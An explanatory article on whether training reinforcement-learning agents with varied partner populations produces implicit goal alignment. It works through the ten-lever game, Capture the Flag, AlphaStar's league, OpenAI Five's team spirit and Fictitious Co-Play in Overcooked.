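# Cooperative play with diverse populations of agents as a route to implicit goal alignment in reinforcement learning

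## What is claimed for training with varied partners

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When other agents or people share the environment, the reward also depends on their actions, so the agent's developers have to choose its training partners. One approach is to train it with many different partners, in the hope that it will then work well with new ones, including people.

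An agent that cooperates well with a stranger seems to have learned what the stranger is trying to do. In implicit goal alignment, the agent acts in line with its partners' goals because of whom it trained with, not because anyone told it those goals. The term covers several claims, and a good result on one may be weak evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary and a very small game.

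### Policies, returns and partners

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode (one play of the game from start to finish) and assigns a probability to each available action. Because the rule can depend on history, a single policy may behave quite differently with two different partners, and most of the hope for training with varied partners depends on this.

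The return is the total reward over an episode. For two policies a and b, J(a, b) denotes the return they can expect when they play together:

J(a, b) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The terms r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less. In short games of fixed length, γ can be 1. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward, so J(a, b) alone measures how well the pair does. In a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, each player has its own return, and one can rise while the other falls.

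The easiest way to get partners is self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself. This amounts to searching for the policy π with the highest J(π, π). Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* why it was safe there. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, so it hardly matters which of them training finds. Cooperative games lack this property. For example, if two robots are heading towards each other and each can swerve left or right, self-play settles on one side at random, and robots from separate training runs then crash half the time.

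A convention, such as "swerve right", is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it is useful only if both partners follow it. To find out how much an agent depends on its conventions, researchers pair agents from separate training runs and see whether they can still work together, a test called cross-play. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) arranges the scores in a cross-play matrix, where the entry in row i and column j is J(πᵢ, πⱼ), the score when policy πᵢ plays with policy πⱼ. If the scores are high on the diagonal and low everywhere else, each policy works only with copies of itself.

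In population play, several agents train together, and each draws its teammates or opponents from the group. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) argues that this does little to prevent private conventions in common-payoff games. Agents get more reward by matching each other, so they drift towards playing alike, and the group ends up not very different from a single self-play agent.

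A common procedure therefore has two stages. The designers first build a partner population, a set of K policies p₁, …, p_K that differ from one another, and freeze them. Then they train one more agent, the cooperator, to work with every member. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, write its objective as an average (confusingly, they call the whole two-stage procedure population play as well):

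maximise over π: (1/K) × [J(π, p₁) + J(π, p₂) + … + J(π, p_K)]

A policy that reaches this maximum is a best response to the population, or to a single partner when K = 1. Because the partners are frozen, the cooperator has to adapt to them. It is then tested with held-out partners, which were not in the population. If it works well with them from the first episode, without further training, it has achieved zero-shot coordination.

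This objective contains only returns, with no term for what a partner wants. Because it averages returns, a cooperator could fail completely with one partner in thirty and still score well. Partly for this reason, Teiletche and colleagues separately report the score with the worst held-out partner.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a simple game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, each scores 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, neither scores. The nine levers have no numbers or colours that the players could have agreed on beforehand.

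Self-play solves the game at once by settling on one of the nine levers that pay 1, so an agent paired with its own copy earns 1. A second training run also settles on one of the nine, but it picks the same lever as the first with probability only 1/9, so the expected return in cross-play is about 0.11. Two separately trained agents could do far better by both choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one with a unique payoff. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, leads agents to make this choice.

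Training with varied partners does not help in this version. Suppose the population holds nine agents, one for each lever that pays 1. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, a best response to these partners picks at random among the nine levers and still earns 1/9 on average. The cooperator has practised with every kind of partner it could meet, but it must act before it has observed anything about its current partner.

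Suppose the same pair now plays ten rounds, each player sees the other's lever after every round, and the partner always pulls the same one of the nine levers. A stubborn agent, which also sticks to one lever, matches in all ten rounds with probability 1/9 and otherwise in none, so its expected score is 10/9, or about 1.11. An agent that guesses once and then copies the partner's last move has an expected score of 1/9 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or about 9.11 in total. No policy can do better against these partners, because the first round is a blind guess and every later round already earns the maximum. Copying is therefore a best response, and the cooperator's objective pushes training towards it. An agent built for this one partner would earn 10, so the generalist loses only about 0.89.

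The training population still has to represent the partners the agent will meet later. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested this with a two-round game in which an agent and its partner scored 1 each time they chose the same one of ten levers. An agent trained with five partners, each of which always chose its own lever, averaged 1.2 with them. It scored 1/5 on average in the first round, when it had to guess, and 1 in the second. With ten partners covering all ten levers, its average fell to 0.6 because it had learned to follow partners only to the five levers used in training. When the experimenters shuffled the levers during training so that the agent met partners using all ten, it averaged 1.1 in both training and testing, the highest average possible with such partners.

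Copying has a worse problem, which adding more levers to the training set does not fix. When two copiers meet, they can keep swapping levers forever. If the first pulls lever 3 and the second pulls lever 7, they pull 7 and 3 in the next round, then 3 and 7 again. They score only if their opening guesses agree, so their expected score over ten rounds is 10/9, the same as for two stubborn agents.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, compare this to the "pavement tango", in which two pedestrians keep stepping aside in the same direction. They analyse a remedy based on tossing a coin. After a failed first round, each player chooses at random between its own first lever and the other's, so every further round succeeds with probability 1/2. With m indistinguishable levers, the players match after 3 − 2/m rounds on average, or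 2 7/9 rounds for nine levers. Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that, for six or more levers, no other protocol that treats all levers and both players alike is faster on average. If the players also keep choosing the same lever once they have matched, they can expect to match in about 8.22 of ten rounds with nine levers.

The expected returns over ten rounds, with every opening lever drawn at random from the nine, make a small cross-play matrix:

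| | Stubborn partner | Copying partner | Coin-tossing partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn agent** | 1.11 | 9.11 | 8.22 |
| **Copying agent** | 9.11 | 1.11 | 8.22 |
| **Coin-tossing agent** | 8.22 | 8.22 | 8.22 |

The best row depends on who is in the population. If all the partners are stubborn, copying is best. Once slightly more than one partner in nine is a copier, the coin-tosser has the higher average. Whoever assembles the population therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the cooperator will be a follower. A population of frozen self-play agents consists largely of stubborn partners.

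Sriraman and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger game, a simulated workshop where two agents must settle on one of several ways to build an object. A cooperator trained by an earlier method called LIPO scored 74 on a normalised scale with partners fixed on one way of working, but 8 with partners that could adapt to some of the conventions. Both agents kept making non-committal moves while waiting for the other to commit. A cooperator trained by another method, Fictitious Co-Play, dropped only from 90 to 83 in the same test, but its score fell from 39 to 14 when the ways of building the object earned different rewards.

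Real vehicles can get stuck in this way too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two driverless Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. The paper also tests large language models in simple coordination games. In one, a player called Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and her partner Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so an Alice playing with a stranger should remove the wall and take a certain 5 points. Most of the models did not do this reliably. Google's Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean a cat, and in one recorded game OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took it to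 mean a dog. Stronger models did not reliably do better. Two small open models found the safe option, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

### Three claims under one name

The most modest claim is that an agent can coordinate with strangers on a reward they share. The lever game tests this, and so does Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup. In both games, the designers specify the goal through the reward function. A match in the lever game earns each player 1, and a delivered soup earns each player the same set number of points. Strouse and colleagues describe such common-payoff games as having a "shared goal" as well as an equal reward. The agent is not told its partner's convention, skill or preferred division of labour, such as which lever the partner favours or which of them should fetch the dishes. A high score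 with a simulated stranger is therefore evidence that the agent can adapt to how its partner works, but not that it discovered what its partner wanted, because they had the same goal from the start.

This is less clear-cut with people, who may also care about not being blocked in a corridor or about having something to do. The reward for soup does not include these preferences. Strouse and colleagues asked their human participants which agents they preferred to play with, which adds information beyond the number of soups.

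A bolder claim is that training with varied partners leads agents to cooperate even when their rewards differ. The standard example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting gives a player a higher reward in that round whatever the other does, yet both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent is trained only on its own reward, so cooperation cannot come from a shared one. It can come from retaliation during training, because if an agent's partners answered defection with defection, cooperating earned it more reward overall. Such an agent has learned how its partners respond, and it may defect against a partner that never retaliates.

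The strongest claim, and the most natural reading of "alignment", is that the agent adopts the partner's own goal. A variant of the lever game shows how this differs from coordination. Suppose the partner wants both players to pull lever 7, but its hand slips and it pulls lever 3 every time. An agent that copies the partner pulls 3. An agent that had adopted the partner's goal would pull 7, or at least do something to help the partner reach it. The ordinary lever reward is 1 when both players pull lever 3 and 0 when they pull different levers, so training on it favours the copier over the helper. The two agents behave identically with every partner whose hand does not slip, so a test with only such partners cannot distinguish them.

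The remaining labels are harder to identify in this case. Helping has to earn the agent reward during training. The designers may give each simulated partner a goal and reward the agent when the partner achieves it, as in assistance games, where the agent and partner share a reward that only the partner knows. The agent then receives no description of the goal, but the simulator contains one for every partner. Or the designers may reward the agent for something else, in which case it will serve the partner's goal only where doing so happens to earn that reward. Training can therefore be "without labels" in the sense that the agent observes none, but the designers have usually written some.

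### An older problem and four views of it

Stone and colleagues posed the underlying problem in 2010, before deep reinforcement learning. They called it ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with teammates without prior agreement. A typical example from 2011 is a robot that joins an existing football team. Treutlein and colleagues summarise the aim as training an agent to do well on average when it joins a randomly chosen team. This amounts to a best response to a distribution of teammates, which is also the cooperator's objective.

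Strouse and colleagues treat ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination as the same thing, but Hu and colleagues distinguish them. In their strict version of zero-shot coordination, the designers may agree on a general training method in advance, and the agent only has to work with others trained for the same purpose. An ad hoc teammate has no such assurance and usually learns about its team during play. In the one-round lever game, for example, choosing the 0.9 lever is excellent if the stranger has reasoned in the same way, but it earns nothing if the stranger is committed to one of the other nine. A person who has never heard of the agent's training method is closer to an ad hoc teammate, so most work with people fits the broader sense of zero-shot coordination, which is success with any unfamiliar partner from the first episode.

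Researchers disagree about what an agent needs to succeed in this broader sense. Strouse and colleagues argue that the most important thing is a sufficiently varied set of partners, which their Fictitious Co-Play method builds without any human data. Others argue that the partners must resemble people, and train with policies that copy recorded human actions (behavioural cloning). Tests often use the same kind of policy as a human proxy, a stand-in for a person. Another view is that the variety of tasks and the way an agent handles conventions matter more than the variety of partners. Some work combines these approaches. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the environment both when it creates the partners and when it trains the cooperator. The view behind assistance games is that no amount of practice with other agents is enough unless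 the agent treats the partner's goal as unknown and explicitly infers it from what the partner does.

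## Cooperation learned from winning: Capture the Flag and StarCraft

The lever game is small enough to solve on paper. Much larger demonstrations of training with varied partners came from competitive video games, where an agent may need its teammates to beat the other side. In Capture the Flag, a mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena, each of two teams has a flag in its base. A player scores by touching the opponents' flag, carrying it home and touching its own flag, which must be in the base at the time. Players can also tag opponents, which makes a flag carrier drop the flag and sends the tagged player back to base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

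In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained DeepMind's For The Win agent to play Capture the Flag two against two. The agent had only the pixels on its own screen and the points it received, and it could not communicate with its teammate outside the game. They wanted a policy that would raise its team's chance of winning whoever the teammate was, a goal they relate to ad hoc teamwork.

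### Thirty agents and two objectives

The population had 30 agents, all learning at the same time. For each match, the training system drew a map and one agent at random. It then added three other agents, favouring those of similar skill, and split the four at random into two teams. An agent's teammate in one match could therefore be its opponent in the next.

Skill estimates came from Elo ratings, the system used in chess, which turn past results into a probability x that one player beats another. The chance of drawing a given co-player was proportional to

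exp(−(x − ½)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

An evenly matched agent had a weight of 1, and an agent that the first would beat five times in six had a weight of about 0.14. Close matches are more useful for training because an agent learns little from a result that is nearly certain beforehand.

The reward was a harder problem. A match takes 4,500 actions per player and ends in a single result. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained an agent by self-play on that result alone, it learned nothing. They therefore gave each For The Win agent its own table of 13 internal rewards, one for each kind of event that the game registers, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. The inner loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on these rewards. Agent p adjusts its policy to maximise

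J_inner = E[wₚ(ρ₀) + γwₚ(ρ₁) + γ²wₚ(ρ₂) + …]

where ρₜ is what happened at step t and wₚ(ρₜ) is the reward that agent p's table gives for it. The average E runs over the maps and over the teammates and opponents that the matchmaking supplies. The outer loop adjusts the table wₚ itself, together with settings φₚ such as the learning rate, to maximise

J_outer = P(agent p's team wins, when p has learned from wₚ with settings φₚ)

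The outer loop worked by selection. The system periodically used two agents' ratings to estimate whether a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If one agent was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger one's neural network, reward table and settings. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again. Reward tables that led to wins therefore spread through the population. Early in training, the agents' tables gave a large reward for picking up the flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled.

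In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's post about the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the agents learned to cooperate from a single signal per match, whether or not their team had won. This is nearly right, but the designers also chose the sign of every internal reward in advance, making a teammate's capture positive and an opponent's negative. Training adjusted these rewards by multiplying them by 0.8 or 1.2, which never changed their signs. Throughout training, every agent therefore received a positive reward when its teammate captured a flag, and selection determined only the size of that reward.

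### How much the population added

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simpler agents, each lacking some part of the full method, and compared them on a game they called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent collected flags on unfamiliar maps. None of the agents below had trained on fetch.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
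| Population, same standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved internal rewards | 23 |
| Full For The Win agent, which adds a network working at two speeds | 37 |

For comparison, the game's scripted bots scored 14, and an agent with the full design that had trained only on fetch scored 44.

Moving from self-play to a population added five flags, fewer than either the evolved rewards or the new network added. Even that gain may not be due to varied partners, because the population runs also tuned the learning rate and other settings, which the self-play runs could not do. Both players in fetch were copies of the same agent, so it measures how well an agent coordinates with itself.

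Jaderberg and colleagues say one limitation of their method is that it is difficult to keep a population diverse. Copying the winners makes agents more alike, which adds to the drift towards similar play that Strouse and colleagues describe in common-payoff games.

### People as teammates

To test their agents with strangers, Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people who had played first-person video games. Each played seven matches in randomly mixed teams of people and agents, on maps new to both. The players did not know which kind of agent they had been matched with, and they could not talk to each other. A team of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two For The Win agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%.

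Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met. The evidence is weak, because a very strong player helps its team even if it ignores its teammate, and the tournament did not compare the agents with equally skilled ones that ignored their teammates.

The players' opinions are more direct evidence. A revised version of the study appeared in *Science* as Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. According to the accompanying DeepMind post, survey participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. The post includes neither figures nor the survey questions. The ratings may also partly reflect skill, because a teammate that captures many flags can seem collaborative even if it does little to help its partner.

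Fast reflexes explain some of that skill. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for people. For the later version, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw everything with a delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games against these agents.

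Two professional games testers had a better chance to look for weaknesses. They played as a team against a fixed pair of agents and could talk freely. On one complicated map, they won consistently after six hours of practice. They worked out which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed with every match, as it had in the agents' training, they found no such strategy. After twelve hours of practice in total, they won 25% of these games and drew 6.3%.

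The 25% figure therefore depends as much on the random maps as on the agents. On a fixed map, two people who planned together could learn the agents' habits faster than the agents could change them.

### Following, camping and defending

To see what the agents had learned, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded matches into two-second pieces and sorted them automatically into 32 groups of similar behaviour. Several groups matched tactics familiar from human play, such as following a teammate who is carrying the flag, defending the home base, and waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. None of the rewards in the table were for these tactics. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the base became more common towards the end. The DeepMind post attributes the change to agents learning to complement each other.

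The agents also kept track of their teammates. One neuron was active only when the teammate was holding the flag, although nobody had trained the network to represent this. The agents first learned about the bases and picking up the flag, and only later about tagging and the teammate's situation.

It is harder to say whether this amounts to teamwork. Futurism's *Pwning Your Friends* repeats a remark Jaderberg made to the New York Times, in which he did not want to define teamwork but said that an agent can wait in the opponents' base only if it relies on its teammates. In one sense it does rely on them, since a teammate has to guard the home base or bring back the previous flag. But an agent would behave the same way if it had learned only that a flag soon appears there and that picking it up earns a reward.

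The neuron is better evidence that the agents had information about their teammates' actions than that they had learned their teammates' goals. They had no need to learn those goals, because every teammate's goal was to win the match.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared agents from different stages of training and found that they behaved most like people after about 200,000 games. As training continued to 450,000 games, the agents kept getting stronger but behaved less like the people they would later play with.

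### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar used related ideas to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army and tries to destroy the other's buildings. AlphaStar played one-on-one, so its results provide evidence that training with varied opponents makes an agent robust, but no evidence about cooperation. It is still relevant because DeepMind worked out in detail which members of a population an agent should train with.

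In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. An agent in self-play may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, forgetting at each step how to beat what it played earlier. One remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its earlier versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents it already beats almost every time.

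Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, instead weighted opponents by difficulty. If the learning agent beats opponent B with probability x_B, it meets B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / (sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C), where f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

The exponent p controls how strongly the weighting favors the hardest opponents. Suppose the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 1, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so the agent plays about 7%, 36% and 57% of its games against them. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of 0, so the agent never plays against it.

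The same three opponents would receive very different shares under other rules:

| Weight given to an opponent | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| For The Win's matchmaking (first co-player drawn) | 4% | 80% | 16% |

AlphaStar used x(1 − x) for agents that were struggling, because an agent that keeps losing to much stronger players also learns little. Vinyals and colleagues describe the default rule as approximately maximising the agent's worst result, whereas the cooperator's objective was an average.

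Someone training a cooperative agent could borrow the rule and have the agent practise most with the partners it scores lowest with. But a low score may only mean that the partner is incompetent, whereas losing to an opponent exposes a real weakness in the agent.

The population, which Vinyals and colleagues call a league, had three kinds of learning agent. They differed mainly in whom they played:

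- Main agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, were the ones that DeepMind would eventually test. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against all past players in the league, chosen by the weighting above. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to older main players that they could no longer beat.
- Main exploiters, also one for each race, played only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once an exploiter beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system saved a frozen copy in the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point.
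- League exploiters, two for each race, trained against the whole league and looked for strategies that nobody in it could beat.

The league accumulated almost 900 players in 44 days. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help someone practise by exposing flaws in their game. The exploiters did have this effect, but they were rewarded for winning rather than for helping, and they improved the main agents only because the designers had arranged the matches so that they would. An agent can thus help another agent a lot without having that as its goal.

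### Where the variety came from

AlphaStar learned its strategies partly from human play. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, they penalized it when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained agent. They also took opening strategies from human games and sometimes rewarded the main agents for following them.

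To measure what each part contributed, they ran smaller experiments on one map with one race. They give the results as Elo ratings on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| **Who was in the league** | |
| Main agents only | 1540 |
| With main exploiters | 1693 |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 |
| **How the main agents used human data** | |
| No human data | 149 |
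| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| With the penalty for departing from human play | 1400 |
| With human opening strategies as well | 1540 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 284 points that the exploiters added would mean winning about 84% of games against the version without them. The league also became harder to exploit. Its relative population performance, which measures this, rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with one kind of exploiter added and 62% with both.

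In a separate comparison, training against past opponents mainly stopped the agent from forgetting how to beat its earlier versions, and barely raised its rating. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1519, compared with 1540 for an equal mix of self-play and weighted past opponents. But the self-play agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against was only 46% on average, compared with 71% for the mix.

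Human data made a far larger difference. Without it, the agent scored 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot. This experiment used only main agents, so it does not show how a full league would do without human data, but DeepMind thought that such a league would also have almost no chance of finding successful strategies. Much of the variety in AlphaStar's training therefore came from human data.

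The finished agents played anonymously on the official game server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not test whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points to published replays in which Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the "cannon rush", an early attack. AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was building. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league, they found that the exploiters gradually lost their ability to find weaknesses as the main agent improved.

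Huang and colleagues changed two things in their own agent, ROA-Star. They made some exploiters pursue particular strategies, either ones that worked well for the main agent or ones it had hardly explored. To help every agent in the league work out its opponent's strategy, they also added a network trained to predict the opponent's hidden units and buildings, and a reward for scouting that improved those predictions. ROA-Star won 35 games and lost 30 against four professionals. AlphaStar had not learned to find out what its current opponent was doing from playing hundreds of varied opponents, and Huang and colleagues got better results by training for this directly. Supporters of explicit goal inference make a similar argument about partners.

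### Team spirit as a number

OpenAI took a more direct approach to teamwork in Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions, Team OG, in April 2019. The system trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. This gave it some variety in opponents but none in teammates, because copies of one network controlled all five heroes.

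The designers wrote cooperation into the reward. Each hero i first earned points ρᵢ of its own, for example for collecting gold, and lost points for dying. A setting called team spirit, τ, then mixed these with the team's average ρ̄:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own points, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team average. Suppose a hero loses 1 point by dying, which lets a teammate collect gold worth 2 points while the other three earn nothing. The team average is 0.2. Ignoring a further adjustment for the enemy team's rewards, the hero that died receives −1 at τ = 0, −0.64 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 1. Its reward is positive only if τ is above 5/6.

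Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1 because they cared about the success of the whole team, but they started at 0.3 and raised it during training. When all five heroes share every reward, each one often gets credit for something it did not do, which makes it harder to learn basic skills. In a smaller experiment, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) presents team spirit as a way to divide credit among teammates. The designers also used team spirit to set how much each hero would give up for the others.

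Berner and colleagues report that the detailed points were important for successful training. In another small experiment, they based the reward only on winning and losing. The agent learned far more slowly and reached a skill rating of 155, compared with 254 for the version that beat Team OG, but it learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently and to coordinate fights late in the game. This reward was also fully shared, since all five heroes won or lost together. The equivalent Capture the Flag agent had learned nothing from wins alone, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why their results differed.

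### The goal that every teammate shared

In both team games, the agents learned when to follow, wait or defend because doing so helped them win matches, which their designers selected for or rewarded. Nobody labelled an action as cooperative or told an agent when to do these things. The designers had also made a teammate's success valuable to each agent, through the positive signs in For The Win's reward table and through OpenAI Five's team spirit.

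The Capture the Flag results therefore support the most modest of the three claims in the previous section, that an agent can coordinate with strangers on a reward they share. Even that support is limited, because the tournament did not separate cooperation from individual skill. The results cannot show that an agent adopts its partner's goal, because the agent's teammates in training always had the same goal it did.

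A human teammate might want something besides winning, such as to practise defending or to let a beginner carry the flag. A For The Win agent has had no reason to notice or act on such a wish, whether it pursues victory itself or only the events that usually lead to victory.

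## The view that varied partners are enough: Fictitious Co-Play

A strong player can win Capture the Flag with little help, so an agent's success with human teammates is weak evidence of cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* and built a simpler test based on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup for a shared score.

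The kitchen is a small grid with ingredient and dish dispensers, pots, counters and a delivery point. At each step, a cook can stand still, move one cell in any of four directions, or interact with the object it is facing. To make a soup, the cooks put three tomatoes in a pot (onions in the original version), wait 20 steps while it cooks, collect the soup in an empty dish and carry it to the delivery point. Each cook and each counter can hold only one item. Every delivery earns both cooks 20 points. Strouse and colleagues, who rebuilt the game for their own experiments, added 1 point for each tomato placed in a pot, to help the agents start learning.

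There are five standard kitchens:

- Cramped is so small that the cooks easily block each other.
- Asymmetric gives each cook a separate room. In one room the tomatoes are far from the pots but the delivery point is close, and in the other it is the reverse, so the cooks do best by dividing the work.
- Ring is a loop in which both cooks must walk clockwise or both anticlockwise.
- Circuit is also a loop. A cook can make soup alone by walking all the way round, but the pair is faster if one passes tomatoes to the other across the counter.
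- Forced separates the cooks completely. One can only pass tomatoes and dishes, and the other can only cook and deliver.

The Forced layout is the strictest test of cooperation because neither cook can deliver a soup alone. In the Circuit layout, a fast cook can score while ignoring its partner.

### Why a population settles on one style

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play and others in a small population that replaced its weakest members with altered copies of its strongest. Both methods produced rigid partners. In Asymmetric, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots. If a person filled the other pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from its usual one. In Ring, agents of both kinds usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept colliding with people who didn't until those people gave way.

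A population can become this uniform even if no agent copies another. When N agents train together in random pairs, agent i tries to maximise

(1/N) × [J(πᵢ, π₁) + J(πᵢ, π₂) + … + J(πᵢ, π_N)]

Every agent i has the same partners, so all the agents are looking for the best response to the same group. Suppose 20 of 32 agents in Ring walk clockwise, and a pair delivers five soups if both walk the same way and one if they block each other. A clockwise agent then averages 3.5 soups per game and an anticlockwise agent 2.5. The anticlockwise agents can deliver more soups by turning round, and each one that does makes clockwise walking more rewarding for the rest. Once they all walk clockwise, no agent gains from being able to walk the other way.

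In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) note that training every agent against all the others gives them the same objective and so discourages variety. They studied competitive games, where being different can still be an advantage. For example, the first agent to play paper in a population that always plays rock wins every game. In Ring, however, the first agent to reverse direction blocks everyone it meets.

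### Training against 96 frozen partners

Fictitious Co-Play avoids this convergence by training the partners separately. In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues train 32 agents in self-play. The agents differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a neural network's initial settings. Each trains for a billion steps, saving a copy, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps. They keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network, the fully trained one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score.

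This gives 32 × 3 = 96 partners. In the second stage, a new agent plays with partners drawn at random from this pool and learns to maximise its average return across all 96, like the cooperator in the lever game. The method's name refers to fictitious self-play, in which an agent plays against its past versions. In the kitchen, past versions represent less skilled cooks.

The different seeds are meant to produce different conventions. Since the 32 runs never interact, agents in one run may learn to walk clockwise and agents in another anticlockwise. If each direction were equally likely, the chance of all 32 runs ending up with the same one would be about one in two billion.

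The checkpoints supply partners with different levels of skill, and they require no extra training because the runs produce them anyway. Untrained partners act more or less at random. They are still useful in training, because a cooperator that spends a third of its games with them earns little if it always waits for the other cook to do its share.

Freezing the partners makes the cooperator do all the adapting. If the partners were still learning, the two sides could adapt to each other and settle on a new private convention. A frozen partner that walks anticlockwise will do so in every game, so the cooperator can score more only by changing its own route. It must also recognise which partner it has, so its network includes a memory of earlier steps in the game. Strouse and colleagues say that this training prepares the agent to follow a person's lead. As the lever game showed, an agent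 that has practised only with partners that never adapt may do badly with one that is also waiting to follow.

### How much the past checkpoints matter

Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with three groups of held-out partners. The first was a human proxy, a policy that copies recorded human play. The second consisted of 60 self-play agents with different seeds, network designs and amounts of training, and the third was the untrained agents among those 60. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in a game of 540 steps, across all five kitchens:

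| Training population | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained partners only, with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All checkpoints, with varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Without the past checkpoints, deliveries fell by more than half with the human proxy and to almost nothing with untrained partners. Varying the networks' size and whether they had memory made up for part of this loss but added nothing when the checkpoints were present. Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained checkpoints together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

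The pool without past checkpoints was also smaller, with 32 partners instead of 96, but size does not explain the difference, because 12 partners of mixed skill were much better training than 32 experts. When Strouse and colleagues used checkpoints from only four self-play runs, which gave 12 partners, the cooperator delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy. Its score rose to 10.2 with 16 runs and 10.6 with 32, then stayed about the same up to 128.

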